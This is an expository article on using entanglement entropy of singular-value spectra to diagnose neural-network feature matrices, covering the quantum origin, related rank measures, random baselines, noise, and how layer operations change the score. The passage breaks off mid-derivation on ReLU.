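# Entanglement entropy of feature matrices as a diagnostic of neural networks

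## What is entanglement entropy, and why apply it to a neural network?

Entanglement entropy, a quantity from quantum physics, measures how far a system of two parts is from being two independent parts, each with a complete description of its own. The formula takes only a table of numbers as input, and since at least 2017 a few researchers have applied it to tables from neural networks, such as the intermediate results of a layer or the changes that training makes to a weight matrix. The result is a single score, which is zero when the table is one column multiplied by one row and rises as the table combines more independent patterns in more equal proportions.

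### Layers, tables and patterns

A neural network computes its output in stages called layers. A layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights learned in training and adds up the products. It then usually applies a simple nonlinear function to the sums, such as one that replaces negative values with zero. The next layer does the same to the results. In *Entangling power of neural networks*, Wang, Paul and Fu (2026) summarise this process as turning an input into hidden features, recombining them repeatedly and producing an output.

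In many networks, a layer outputs a table of numbers, here called a feature matrix and written $V$. In a language model, the table has a row for each token (a word or a piece of one) and a column for each coordinate of the vector that represents the token. A neural operator is a network that maps one function to another, such as the temperature along a rod now to the temperature an hour later. Its table has a row for each position on the rod and a column for each channel, which is one of the values the network keeps at every position.

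Some feature matrices are very simple. In a basic opening step that Song, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Reformulating Neural Operators in d+1 Dimensions for Embedding Evolution*, describe, the network multiplies the input value at each position by a learned list of numbers, one per channel. Suppose the temperatures at three positions are 1, 2 and 3, and the numbers for two channels are 1 and 4. Then

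$$V=\begin{pmatrix}1&4\\2&8\\3&12\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1\\2\\3\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&4\end{pmatrix}.$$

A matrix of this form, one column times one row, is called separable. If a later layer turned the 12 into a 0, the matrix would no longer be separable, and you would need to add two such products to reproduce it.

The singular value decomposition finds the products for any matrix:

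$$V=\sum_m \sigma_m\,u_m v_m^{\mathsf T},\qquad \sigma_1\ge\sigma_2\ge\dots\ge 0.$$

Each term is a separable table. The column vector $u_m$ gives a profile over the rows (here, positions), the row vector $v_m^{\mathsf T}$ gives a profile over the columns (channels), and the singular value $\sigma_m$ gives the strength of the pattern. All the profiles have length one. The $u_m$ are perpendicular to each other, as are the $v_m$, so no pattern repeats part of another. The number of terms is at most the number of rows or columns, whichever is smaller.

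The squares of the singular values add up to the sum of all squared entries of the table. Keeping only the $r$ strongest patterns gives the best possible approximation with $r$ terms, and its squared error is the sum of the squared singular values left out. The share $\sigma_m^2/\sum_k\sigma_k^2$ is therefore the fraction of the table's total squared size that pattern $m$ carries. Entanglement entropy depends only on these shares, which are called the spectral weights.

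### The quantum original

A pure state is a complete description of a quantum system. For a qubit, a system that yields 0 or 1 on measurement, it consists of two complex numbers called amplitudes, and the squared magnitude of each amplitude is the probability of the corresponding outcome. Two qubits have four joint outcomes (00, 01, 10 and 11) and so four amplitudes. Kourousias, Carrato and colleagues (2026), in *Quantum Computing through Computational Imaging*, arrange them as a matrix, with the outcome of the first qubit choosing the row and that of the second choosing the column:

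$$C=\begin{pmatrix}c_{00}&c_{01}\\c_{10}&c_{11}\end{pmatrix},\qquad \sum_{i,j}|c_{ij}|^2=1.$$

If two people prepare the qubits independently, each joint amplitude is the product of one amplitude from each side, so $C$ is a column times a row. Physicists call such a state a product state. Every other pure state of the pair is entangled. A pure state of two qubits is therefore entangled exactly when the determinant of $C$, $c_{00}c_{11}-c_{01}c_{10}$, is nonzero.

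The singular value decomposition of $C$ writes the state as a sum of product states. Physicists call this the Schmidt decomposition and the singular values Schmidt coefficients. *The Role of Relative Entropy in Quantum Information Theory* traces the decomposition to a 1907 work by Schmidt. For larger systems, we divide the particles into two groups, use the joint configurations of one group to label the rows of a matrix and those of the other to label the columns, and decompose the matrix in the same way. This choice of rows and columns is called the bipartition, and a different bipartition of the same state can give different Schmidt coefficients.

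Now suppose an observer has access to the first qubit only. Everything this observer can predict is in the reduced density matrix, which comes from summing over the outcomes of the qubit that is out of reach:

$$\rho_A=CC^{\dagger},\qquad (\rho_A)_{ii'}=\sum_j c_{ij}\,c_{i'j}^{*}.$$

The dagger means swapping rows with columns and taking complex conjugates. When we insert the singular value decomposition, the profiles of the second qubit drop out because they are perpendicular and have length one. This leaves $\rho_A=\sum_m\sigma_m^2\,u_mu_m^{\dagger}$, so the eigenvalues of the reduced density matrix are the squared Schmidt coefficients. Wu and Scholes (2023) point out in *Foundations of Quantum Information for Physical Chemistry* that an observer of the second qubit finds the same nonzero eigenvalues.

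The von Neumann entropy of the reduced density matrix is the entanglement entropy of the pair:

$$S=-\operatorname{Tr}(\rho_A\ln\rho_A)=-\sum_m\sigma_m^2\ln\sigma_m^2,$$

where a term with $\sigma_m=0$ counts as zero. The squared coefficients are non-negative and add up to one, so they behave like probabilities, and the right-hand side is the Shannon entropy of that list, the standard measure of uncertainty in information theory. The quantum version is the older of the two. According to the review by Sepúveda Fontaine and Amigó (2025), in *Applications of Entropy in Data Analysis and Machine Learning*, von Neumann carried the entropy of statistical mechanics over to quantum theory in 1927, and Shannon founded information theory on the same formula in 1948. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat; with logarithms to base 2 it is the bit.

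Wu and Scholes work through both ends of the scale for two qubits. Their product state and the Bell state, the standard example of a fully entangled pair, have the tables

$$C_{\text{product}}=\tfrac12\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\1&-1\end{pmatrix},\qquad C_{\text{Bell}}=\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The product table is the column $(1,1)$ times the row $(1,-1)$, up to scale. Its singular values are 1 and 0, and $S=-1\ln 1=0$. The Bell table has two equal singular values of $1/\sqrt2$, hence two weights of one half, and

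$$S=-\tfrac12\ln\tfrac12-\tfrac12\ln\tfrac12=\ln 2\approx 0.693\text{ nats},$$

or one bit. This is the most that two qubits can reach. In general the ceiling is the logarithm of the number of rows or columns, whichever is smaller. The reduced density matrix of the Bell state is half the identity matrix, so either observer alone faces a fair coin even though the description of the pair leaves nothing out. Between the extremes lies a state with amplitudes $1/2$ for 00 and $\sqrt3/2$ for 11, which scores about 0.562.

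The entropy depends on how the rows of the table relate to one another, which the sizes of the entries alone do not determine. A high entropy does not mean that many entries are nonzero: the product state above has four amplitudes of equal size and zero entropy, while the Bell state has only two nonzero amplitudes and the maximum entropy. Flipping the sign of the lower-right entry in the product table leaves the probability of each of the four outcomes at one quarter, but both singular values become $1/\sqrt2$ and the entropy rises from 0 to $\ln 2$.

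In physics, entanglement entropy also has a practical meaning. Bennett, Bernstein and colleagues showed in *Concentrating Partial Entanglement by Local Operations* that two distant observers who share many identical, partly entangled pairs can concentrate the entanglement into fewer, fully entangled pairs, called Bell pairs, by acting only on their own particles. For a large supply, the yield per original pair approaches the entropy in bits. The state with score 0.562 nats has 0.811 bits, so a thousand such pairs would give roughly 811 Bell pairs. This gives physicists a good reason to prefer this formula to other summaries of the singular values, but the reason doesn't apply to neural networks, which have no pairs to concentrate.

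### From amplitudes to features

Nothing in the formula itself refers to particles. Take any matrix that is not entirely zero and divide every entry by the square root of the sum of squared entries. The squares now add up to one, which is all that a table of amplitudes has to satisfy. A feature matrix scaled in this way has the form of a two-part pure state, with the rows as one subsystem and the columns as the other, and the entropy follows from its spectral weights:

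$$p_m=\frac{\sigma_m^2}{\sum_k\sigma_k^2},\qquad S=-\sum_m p_m\ln p_m.$$

For the rod with three positions and two channels, the separable table scores 0. Replacing the 12 with a 0 gives singular values of about 9.25 and 2.90, weights of 0.91 and 0.09, and a score of 0.30 nats. The scaling discards the matrix's overall magnitude, so multiplying a feature matrix by a thousand doesn't change its score.

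The calculation is valid for any matrix, but its resemblance to quantum entanglement is only formal. Kourousias and colleagues warn that a non-separable matrix does not make an image quantum-entangled, since physical entanglement requires a joint state of two physical subsystems. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) use the term "artificial" for the same reason in *Artificial Entanglement in the Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* and treat the entropy purely as a mathematical tool.

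Users of the score hope to learn how far separate descriptions of the rows and the columns suffice at each layer. A feature matrix with 1,000 positions and 32 channels has 32,000 entries, but if it is separable, 1,032 numbers determine it. Every position then has the same channel profile, scaled up or down, and the 32 channels hold no more than one channel would. A higher score means that several profiles are in substantial use and that different positions combine them differently. Following the score from layer to layer should show where such structure arises and where it collapses again. Song and colleagues call for ways of comparing neural operators beyond the final test error. A curve of scores would be one candidate, though they do not propose it for that purpose.

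Earlier work applied entanglement entropy to the function that a whole network computes. In *Deep Learning and Quantum Entanglement*, Levine, Yakira and colleagues (2017) divided the input of an image classifier into two regions and used the entropy to measure how far the network's function is from a product of one function of each region. If it is exactly such a product, the network cannot model any interaction between the regions. A designer who expects the left and right halves of a picture to be closely related, as in a photograph of a face, would want an architecture that permits high entropy for that split. High entropy in this setting indicates a capacity to model such relationships. The entropy of a feature matrix instead describes one particular table, and it is less obvious whether high or low is better.

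"Separate descriptions" also has a narrow meaning here. The singular value decomposition describes each side by a list of numbers and recombines the lists only by multiplying matching entries and adding the products. A state of $n$ Bell pairs needs $2^n$ terms in such a sum. Wang and colleagues show that if the lists may instead be recombined by a polynomial of degree $n$ in the numbers from each side, roughly $0.29n$ numbers per side are enough when $n$ is large. Because neural networks contain many nonlinear steps, a feature matrix with a high score may still have a short description that later layers could use but that the score does not reflect.

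Researchers have applied the formula to different objects. Song and colleagues applied it to hidden states, which are the feature matrices between layers. Chen and colleagues applied it to the weight changes from fine-tuning a language model and to its attention matrices, the tables of how strongly each token draws on every other. Levine and colleagues, and more recently *Quantum-Inspired Robust and Scalable SAR Object Classification* (2026), a paper on radar images, treat the entire model as one very large table of coefficients, represented by a network of smaller tables (a tensor network). Their score therefore describes the model itself and requires no input data.

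## How is a feature matrix turned into a score, and what counts as high?

The calculation is the same for every object researchers apply the formula to, and it takes a few lines of code. Researchers need to take more care in choosing which indices form the rows and which form the columns, and in interpreting the result, which means little unless they compare it with the score for a random matrix of the same size.

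### The calculation, step by step

Song and colleagues set out the procedure as an algorithm for the hidden states of neural operators. In one of their test problems, the network predicts the pressure of a fluid in a porous material. It works on a grid of 85 by 85 points and keeps 32 channels at each point, so a layer's output for one sample of material is a block of 85 × 85 × 32 numbers. Scoring the block takes five steps:

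1. Choose the bipartition. Song and colleagues put position on one side and channel on the other.
2. Flatten the block into a matrix. The grid points become 7,225 rows and the channels remain as 32 columns. The order of the rows makes no difference to the singular values.
3. Compute the singular values $\sigma_1,\dots,\sigma_{32}$.
4. Square each singular value and divide by the sum of the squares, which gives the spectral weights $p_m$.
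5. Take the Shannon entropy $S$ of the weights.

Software can compute the squared singular values as the eigenvalues of the small matrix $V^{\mathsf T}V$, here 32 by 32, without decomposing the long matrix.

The first step, choosing what goes on the rows and columns, can change the score completely. Suppose a layer's features form a diagonal stripe across the grid, with the same shape in every channel. If the rows are positions and the columns are channels, the matrix is separable and scores 0. If the rows are the first grid coordinate and the columns combine the second coordinate with the channels, each of the 85 rows is nonzero in a different place. The rows are then perpendicular and equally long, so the score is $\ln 85\approx 4.44$, the highest possible for a matrix of that shape. Both scores are correct, but the first is about the channels and the second is about the geometry of the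 picture.

The score also depends on whether the table holds one input or many. For example, two inputs might each give a separable table, one using only the first channel and the other only the second. Each table scores 0, but if they have the same overall magnitude, stacking them gives a table with two equal patterns and a score of $\ln 2$. A network can therefore have a low average score on single inputs and a high score on a batch.

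In *Surfing the Activation Wave* (2026), Goel, Agrawal and colleagues also score several layers of a language model at once by placing their tables side by side, which makes each token's row longer. They use the score to choose which layers of a large model to pass on to a small one that guesses the large model's next words.

### A worked example

Consider the table

$$V=\begin{pmatrix}5&2&2\\2&5&2\\2&2&5\end{pmatrix}.$$

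Its singular values are 9, 3 and 3. The overall scale drops out, so we can work with 3, 1 and 1. The squares are 9, 1 and 1, which add up to 11, and the spectral weights are $9/11\approx0.818$ and twice $1/11\approx0.091$. Then

$$S=-0.818\ln0.818-2\times0.091\ln0.091\approx0.164+0.436=0.600\text{ nats}.$$

The two weak patterns carry 18% of the squared size but contribute almost three quarters of the score. The exponential of the score, $e^{0.600}\approx1.82$, is the effective rank, or the number of equally strong patterns that would give the same entropy. A separable table has weights 1, 0, 0, so its score is 0 and its effective rank is 1. Three equal singular values give weights of one third each, so the score is $\ln3\approx1.10$ and the effective rank is 3. The example also has three patterns, but one is so dominant that the effective rank is below 2.

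### The same number as matrix-based entropy

Many machine-learning papers call this quantity matrix-based entropy and compute it from a Gram matrix, which records how similar each row of the table is to every other row. A function called a kernel defines the similarity. The linear kernel is the inner product of two rows, which is the sum of the products of their matching entries, so the Gram matrix is $K=VV^{\mathsf T}$. The entropy is computed from the eigenvalues of $K$, each divided by their sum.

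With the linear kernel, and without subtracting any averages, the two definitions agree for every table. The matrix $K$ has the same form as the reduced density matrix of a table of amplitudes, so inserting the singular value decomposition again removes the column profiles and leaves $K=\sum_m\sigma_m^2\,u_mu_m^{\mathsf T}$. Its nonzero eigenvalues are the squared singular values of $V$. Dividing them by their sum, the trace of $K$, gives the spectral weights, so the entropies are equal. Goel and colleagues include this identity in their definition. In the worked example, $K$ has 33 on the diagonal and 24 elsewhere. Its eigenvalues are 81, 9 and 9 and its trace is 99, so the weights are again 0.818, 0.091 and 0.091.

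The identity also shows that the score depends only on the inner products between rows, so two layers whose rows have the same lengths and pairwise angles have the same score, whatever their channels represent.

Sanchez Giraldo, Rao and Principe (2012), in *Measures of Entropy from Data Using Infinitely Divisible Kernels*, originally developed matrix-based entropy to measure the entropy of a data set without first estimating its probability distribution, which is hard when each sample has many coordinates. They treat the rows as independent samples and favour infinitely divisible kernels, a class to which the linear kernel does not in general belong.

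Their definition also contains a normalisation that some later users drop. As *Robust and Fast Measure of Information via Low-rank Representation* (2022) spells out, it replaces $K$ by

$$A_{ij}=\frac1n\,\frac{K_{ij}}{\sqrt{K_{ii}K_{jj}}},$$

where $n$ is the number of rows. For the linear kernel, the fraction is the cosine of the angle between rows $i$ and $j$. The result is the score of the table after every row has been scaled to length one, and it equals the score of the original table only if the rows had equal lengths to begin with.

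Scaling the rows to equal length can change the score a lot. The table for three positions on a rod, with rows (1, 4), (2, 8) and (3, 0), scores 0.30 nats without scaling and 0.61 with it. The first two rows point in the same direction and carry 90% of the squared size in the original table, but only two thirds after scaling, so the third row has more weight. A reported "matrix-based entropy" can be either number, or a third one if the kernel is nonlinear.

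### Relatives of the score

Several other summaries of the singular values are in use, and most of them belong to one family. The Rényi entropy of order $\alpha$ is

$$S_\alpha=\frac{1}{1-\alpha}\ln\sum_m p_m^{\alpha}.$$

As $\alpha$ approaches 1, the Rényi entropy of order $\alpha$ becomes the Shannon entropy, which is the score. At order 2 it is $-\ln\sum_m p_m^2$, and its exponential, $1/\sum_m p_m^2$, is the participation ratio. As $\alpha$ grows without limit, the entropy depends only on the largest weight, and its exponential tends to the stable rank, $1/p_1=\sum_m\sigma_m^2/\sigma_1^2$. At order 0, the exponential is the number of nonzero singular values, which is the ordinary rank.

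*Optimal Estimation of Schatten Norms of a rectangular Matrix* (2021) notes that low orders are more sensitive to small singular values, and that all such measures equal the true rank when the nonzero singular values are equal. When they are unequal, the measures fall as the order rises. *Connectivity structure and dynamics of nonlinear recurrent neural networks* (2024) derives this ordering for the score and the participation ratio from Jensen's inequality. The logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms, so $\ln\sum_m p_m\,p_m\ge\sum_m p_m\ln p_m$. Negating both sides gives $S_2\le S$.

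The table compares these measures on the worked example and on a second set of weights that has one strong pattern and a long tail of weak ones.

| Measure | Formula | Singular values 3, 1, 1 | One weight of 0.7, thirty of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank | number of nonzero $\sigma_m$ | 3 | 31 |
| Effective rank | $e^{S}$ | 1.82 | 5.11 |
| Participation ratio | $1/\sum_m p_m^2$ | 1.46 | 2.03 |
| Stable rank | $1/p_1$ | 1.22 | 1.43 |
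| Effective rank from unsquared values | $e^{H}$, with weights $\sigma_m/\sum_k\sigma_k$ | 2.59 | 24.1 |

*Connectivity structure and dynamics* concludes that the participation ratio and the effective rank characterise a system in similar ways. That is fair for many spectra, but when a spectrum has a long tail, which of two tables counts as "more entangled" can depend on the measure. A table with two equal patterns has an effective rank, participation ratio and stable rank of 2. The long-tailed table in the last column has a much higher effective rank, almost the same participation ratio and a lower stable rank.

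The choice should depend on the purpose. *BenchScope* (2026), which estimates how many independent abilities an AI benchmark measures, uses the participation ratio because weak patterns inflate it less, and the method should avoid overstating a benchmark's breadth. The participation ratio also takes little computation, because $\sum_m p_m^2$ equals the sum of the squared entries of $K$ divided by the squared trace of $K$, so no decomposition is necessary. In the worked example, this sum is $6723/9801\approx0.686$, and its inverse, the participation ratio, is about 1.46.

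*Differential Functionalism* (2026) gives a helpful way to read the participation ratio. With $r$ nonzero singular values, it is

$$\frac{r}{1+(s/\mu)^2},$$

where $\mu$ is the mean of the squared singular values and $s$ their standard deviation. It is the rank, reduced by a penalty for unevenness. *Covariance Kernels on Unordered Pair Spaces* (2026), which concerns statistical models of networks, reports the rank, the effective rank and the ratio of a covariance matrix's trace to its largest eigenvalue side by side, since a matrix can have many nonzero directions and still behave like a much smaller one. If the matrix is the Gram matrix $K$, that last ratio is the stable rank of $V$.

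Papers use the name "effective rank" for more than one formula. Roy and Vetterli introduced it in 2007 as the exponential of an entropy. According to *The low-rank hypothesis of complex systems* (2022), the weights in that entropy are the unsquared singular values divided by their sum, though one could also use the squares. *OpticalRec* (2026), on recommendation systems, follows the unsquared version. *It's the Geometry, Not the Model* (2026), on brain-scan classification, applies the same kind of formula to the eigenvalues of a covariance matrix. Those eigenvalues are proportional to the squared singular values of the data table after the column averages are subtracted, so this study in effect uses the squared version. *Differential Functionalism* uses "effective rank" for the participation ratio.

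Leaving out the squares gives weak patterns far more weight, as the last row of the table shows. A pattern a tenth as strong as another counts for a hundredth as much with squares and a tenth as much without. Only the squared version equals the entanglement entropy. An effective rank of 24 in one paper and 5 in another could describe the same layer if only the second uses squares.

### The ceiling and the random baseline

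Like the entanglement entropy of a quantum state, the score of a feature matrix lies between 0 and $\ln m$, where $m$ is the smaller of the two dimensions. *Page Curve of average subsystem entropy* (2025) interprets the entropy by where it falls in this range.

It would be natural to take the middle of this scale as ordinary and the top as remarkable. In fact most tables are near the top. Page (1993), in *Average Entropy of a Subsystem*, asked how much entropy a subsystem has on average if the whole system is in a random pure state. In terms of tables, this means filling an $m$ by $n$ matrix, with $m\le n$, with independent Gaussian random numbers and computing the score. When both dimensions are large, the average is

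$$\langle S\rangle\approx\ln m-\frac{m}{2n}.$$

A short argument shows where the second term comes from. Write each weight as $1/m+\delta_i$. The deviations $\delta_i$ add up to zero, and if they are small, expanding the logarithm gives

$$S\approx\ln m-\frac m2\sum_i\delta_i^2,\qquad \sum_i\delta_i^2=\sum_i p_i^2-\frac1m.$$

Lubkin calculated in 1978 that the average of $\sum_i p_i^2$ is $(m+n)/(mn+1)$, close to $1/m+1/n$. The deviations thus contribute about $1/n$, and the entropy falls short of the ceiling by about $m/(2n)$. Random columns are only roughly perpendicular, and their chance alignments make some patterns slightly stronger than others.

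The argument assumes small deviations, so it covers only tables that are much longer than they are wide. Page extended the result to square tables. He started from the joint probability of the weights, which contains the factor $(p_i-p_j)^2$ for every pair, so two weights are unlikely to be nearly equal. Finding how the weights are distributed is mathematically the same problem as finding where electric charges that repel each other along a line come to rest. Page solved for the density of charges and integrated the entropy over it. In a large square table the weights range from almost zero to about four times their average, but the formula still holds. *Exact analytical relation between the entropies and the dominant eigenvalue* (2022) obtains the same result directly from the spectrum of large random matrices.

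Page also conjectured an exact formula,

$$\langle S\rangle=\sum_{k=n+1}^{mn}\frac1k-\frac{m-1}{2n},$$

after working out the cases $m=2$ and $m=3$ and checking $m=4$ and $m=5$ by computer. Physicists have since proved it. For a table of 32 by 32, both versions give about 2.97 nats, against a ceiling of $\ln 32\approx3.47$. The corresponding effective rank is about 19. For comparison, the average participation ratio is about 16 and the stable rank 8 to 9.

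The gap between a random table and the ceiling depends on the shape of the table:

| Table | Ceiling, $\ln m$ | Random baseline | Effective rank of the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 × 32 | 3.47 | 2.97 | 19 of 32 |
| 128 × 64 | 4.16 | 3.91 | 50 of 64 |
| 7,225 × 32 | 3.466 | 3.464 | 31.9 of 32 |
| 2,048 × 2,048 | 7.62 | 7.12 | 1,242 of 2,048 |

For a square table, the baseline entropy is always half a nat below the maximum, which corresponds to an effective rank of about 61% of its maximum. For a long table, such as the one from the porous-material problem, the baseline and maximum entropy are practically the same.

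Page's formula is for complex numbers, while networks usually work with real ones. Kumar and Pandey (2011), in *Entanglement in random pure states*, showed that real Gaussian tables follow the same approximation when they are large and score slightly lower when they are small. The average for a 2 by 2 table is 0.277 with real numbers and 0.333 with complex ones, and for a 6 by 6 table it is 1.261 and 1.308. By their figures, a real random 3 by 3 table averages 0.600, the same as the worked example with singular values 3, 1 and 1. The 3 by 2 table for the rod scores 0.30, below the average of 0.398 for real random tables of that size.

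A high score therefore doesn't show that a network has learned anything. Before turning to language models, Chen and colleagues checked the baseline on a random matrix of real numbers with 2,048 rows and columns. They reshaped it into a chain of 22 indices with two values each and computed the entropy at every division of the chain into a left and a right part. The results closely matched Page's prediction. (Their version of the formula has an extra $\ln 2$ in the second term, which is correct for bits but not for nats.) When they kept only the 32 strongest patterns at each division, the entropy reached a plateau instead, because the entropy of 32 patterns cannot exceed $\ln 32$.

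The most informative scores are those far below the baseline, which mean that the entries are related in a way that independent random numbers would not be. The score can't distinguish useful structure from a layer that has collapsed onto one pattern. A common offset in all rows also lowers it. A score can be clearly above the baseline only if the table is close to square and its patterns are more equal in strength than chance would produce.

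The baseline is different for other Rényi entropies. *Average Rényi Entropy of a Subsystem in Random Pure State* (Kim, Hwang and colleagues, 2023) gives an average of about $\ln m-\frac{\alpha}{2n}\left(m-\frac1m\right)$ for large $n$. At order 2, the average falls below $\ln m$ by twice as much as it does for the score. The formula works well for long tables but not for square ones. At 32 by 32, it gives an order-2 entropy of 2.47, while Lubkin's average implies about 2.77.

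### Too few rows

The number of rows affects the score in two ways, the first of which is by limiting its maximum. *BenchScope* gives an extreme example, a table with 3 rows and 3,098 columns, for which no measure of this kind can exceed 3 patterns. A low value there may only mean that the table has too few rows. The same problem arises in language models, where the embedding often has thousands of coordinates but a prompt may have only a few dozen tokens. A prompt of 20 tokens cannot score above $\ln20\approx3.0$, whereas one of 2,000 tokens can reach 7.6 if the embedding has at least 2,000 coordinates, so a comparison of their raw scores would largely reflect their lengths.

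The second effect is a bias that puts the measured score below the ceiling. Suppose 32 channels vary independently and equally strongly, so that with unlimited data the score would be $\ln32\approx3.47$. For these same channels, we would measure about 2.97 with 32 rows, 3.22 with 64 rows, 3.42 with 320 rows and 3.46 with 3,200 rows. In this case, we need about ten times as many rows as channels to bring the error below 0.05 nats.

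Sanchez Giraldo and colleagues prove bounds on how quickly the eigenvalues of a Gram matrix converge as samples accumulate, and these bounds do not depend on the number of coordinates. They are compatible with the rule of ten rows per channel because they concern the eigenvalues, while the rule concerns their entropy. In the random table, the squared errors of the weights add up to about $1/n$, however many channels there are. The resulting error in the entropy is $m/2$ times that sum, because the same error in a weight changes the entropy more when the weights are small.

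When a neural operator runs on a finer grid, the extra rows in its feature matrix add little new information because the additional points mostly fill in values between the old ones. Once the grid is fine enough to resolve the features, doubling the number of points multiplies all the squared singular values by about two, so the normalized weights used in the score stay nearly the same. Scores from two such grids are therefore comparable despite their different numbers of rows. On an uneven mesh, however, regions with many points contribute more to the score.

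One way to compare texts of different lengths is to reduce them all to the same number of rows. Goel and colleagues cut the sequence of tokens into blocks of 32 and average over the blocks and over 200 sample texts, which gives one table of 32 rows per layer and a maximum score of 3.47. Each row is then the mean of many unrelated tokens, which brings the rows closer to the layer's overall mean and to each other. A low score for such a table therefore doesn't show that the individual tokens had similar features.

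### Added noise

Noise raises the score. Adding independent random numbers to a separable table of 1,000 by 32 raises the score from 0 to about 0.09 when the noise makes up 1% of the total squared size, and to 0.65 when it makes up 10%. The score at 10% is higher than in the worked example and gives an effective rank of about 1.9, although the table still has only one substantial pattern. The participation ratio is then 1.23 and the stable rank 1.11. The score reacts more strongly than these two measures because nearly all of the noise is divided among 31 weak patterns, and a small weight adds much more to the entropy than its share of the total.

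Noise can even hide patterns from the score that other methods find easily. *Evaluating Singular Value Thresholds for DNN Weight Matrices* (Nishikawa, Shimizu and Hashiguchi, 2025) treats a trained weight matrix as a signal plus random noise. The singular values of pure noise fall within a band given by the Marchenko–Pastur distribution, and values above the band indicate signal. In a test with artificial data, the signal had two patterns, with strengths 3 and 2. For a 100 by 200 matrix, the noise band runs from about 0.3 to 1.7.

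Their formula relates the true strength $\theta$ of a pattern to the observed singular value $\gamma$. Solved for the observed value, with noise of unit strength and $q=m/n$, it reads

$$\gamma^2=\frac{(\theta^2+1)(\theta^2+q)}{\theta^2}.$$

The two patterns should therefore appear at about 3.25 and 2.37. These values are somewhat inflated but well above the band, so counting the values above it gives two patterns. The observed profiles were also close to the true ones, with a squared cosine of 0.94 for the stronger pattern and 0.86 for the weaker one.

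The signal alone has weights of 0.69 and 0.31, which give an entropy of 0.62. Adding the noise, whose squared size is about 100 compared with 13 for the signal, raises the entropy to about 4.2, close to the 4.36 of a purely random table of this shape. The effective rank rises from 1.9 to almost 70.

Removing all singular values inside the noise band before computing the entropy would avoid this, but it requires estimating a threshold. For weight matrices the correction could be substantial. In one layer of an image classifier that Nishikawa and colleagues trained on handwritten digits, only 11 of 4,096 singular values lay above the threshold. The threshold is harder to justify for feature matrices, because the noise band is based on the assumption that the entries are independent, and the features at neighbouring positions or of successive tokens are usually related.

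## Which operations in a network raise or lower the score?

Most layers multiply the feature matrix by other matrices, add something to it, and apply a nonlinear function to each entry. Multiplying from the left combines rows, so it can carry information between positions or tokens, while multiplying from the right combines only the channels within each row. Linear algebra limits how each operation can change the singular values, and hence the score.

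### Rotations

An orthogonal matrix rotates or reflects vectors without changing their lengths or the angles between them. If $Q$ and $R$ are orthogonal, then

$$QVR=\sum_m\sigma_m\,(Qu_m)(v_m^{\mathsf T}R).$$

The new profiles still have length one and are still perpendicular to each other, so this is the singular value decomposition of the new table. The singular values, and therefore the score, are unchanged.

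Reordering the rows is a multiplication of this kind, and so is the Fourier transform, which rewrites a list of values as a sum of waves. The Fourier transform's matrix is complex, but the argument also holds for complex numbers, up to an overall scale. After a Fourier transform over positions, every row depends on every original row, yet the score is the same. The neural operator of Song and colleagues also applies a Fourier transform along the channels. That step cannot change the score either, so any change must come from what the network does before it transforms back.

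### One matrix on each side

For general matrices $A$ and $B$, each term $\sigma_m u_mv_m^{\mathsf T}$ of $V$ becomes $\sigma_m(Au_m)(v_m^{\mathsf T}B)$ in the product $AVB$. This adds no terms, so the rank cannot rise. A separable table has one term, so it stays separable and its score stays zero, whatever $A$ and $B$ are.

If the table has at least two patterns, the score can rise or fall. The table with rows (3, 0) and (0, 1) has weights 0.9 and 0.1 and a score of 0.33. Multiplying its second channel by 3 makes the patterns equally strong and raises the score to $\ln2\approx0.69$. Deleting the second channel lowers the score to 0. A Fourier layer that discards high frequencies can also raise or lower the score, because it multiplies the table from the left by a non-orthogonal matrix.

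The same limit applies to the opening step of a neural operator. If the network receives only the input value at each position, the first feature matrix is separable. But in the porous-material problem, Song and colleagues also supply the two grid coordinates of each point. The opening step then multiplies a three-column table by a matrix of weights, so the result can have up to three patterns and a score of up to $\ln3\approx1.10$ before the first real layer.

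Layer normalisation, a standard step in language models, also has this form for any given input. It subtracts each row's average from the row's entries and divides by their standard deviation, then multiplies each channel by a learned factor and adds a learned offset. *Rank, Head-Channel Non-Identifiability, and Symmetry Breaking* (Cirrincione, 2026) shows that without the offset, the rank stays exactly the same under mild conditions. The score generally changes, because rescaling rows changes the relative strength of the patterns, as it did for the three positions on the rod.

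### Sums of such maps

A linear layer can do more if it adds up several products,

$$V'=\sum_{r=1}^{R}A_rVB_r.$$

Each product has at most the rank of $V$, so $V'$ can have up to $R$ times that rank. For example, a separable table can become one with $R$ patterns.

Fourier layers in neural operators can raise the rank of the feature matrix $V$ because they can mix the channels differently at each frequency. A layer applies a Fourier transform to $V$ over positions, multiplies the channels at each frequency $k$ by a separate matrix $B_k$, and transforms back. If $P_k$ is the matrix that extracts the part of a signal with frequency $k$, the layer computes $\sum_kP_kVB_k$. With the same $B$ at every frequency, the sum reduces to $(\sum_kP_k)VB$, which cannot have a higher rank than $V$.

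With two positions there are only two frequencies, the average and the difference. Take the separable table with rows (1, 0) and (0, 0). Its average part has rows (½, 0) and (½, 0), and its difference part has rows (½, 0) and (−½, 0). Suppose the layer leaves the average part alone and moves the difference part into the second channel. The sum is

$$\begin{pmatrix}\tfrac12&\tfrac12\\[2pt]\tfrac12&-\tfrac12\end{pmatrix},$$

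whose rows are perpendicular and equally long. The score has gone from 0 to $\ln2$ in one linear step.

Song and colleagues build the channel matrix at each frequency as the sum of two matrices, one acting on the channels directly and one on their Fourier transform. If each part is restricted, the sum allows a wider choice of matrices than one part alone. With 32 channels and diagonal parts, for example, the sums form a space of 63 dimensions, compared with 32 for a single diagonal matrix. The sum is still a single channel matrix at each frequency, so adding the second part does not raise the limit on the rank.

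### Nonlinear functions

The limits on rank no longer hold once the network applies a nonlinear function to every entry. The function that replaces negative values with zero is called ReLU. Applied to a separable table, it can give

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}\;\longrightarrow\;\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The column $(1,-1)$ times the row $(1,-1)$ gives a matrix that scores 0. Applying ReLU to this matrix gives the $2\times2$ identity, which scores $\ln2$, the maximum for its size. The score rises even though ReLU works on each entry separately. Each row of the result depends only on the same row of the input, so nothing has moved between positions.

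We can work out exactly what ReLU does to a separable table. Write $u_+$ for the positive entries of $u$ and $u_-$ for the sizes of its negative entries, with zeros elsewhere. An entry $u_iv_j$ is positive only if both factors are positive or both are negative, so

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(uv^{\mathsf T})=u_+v_+^{\mathsf T}+u_-v_-^{\mathsf T}.$$

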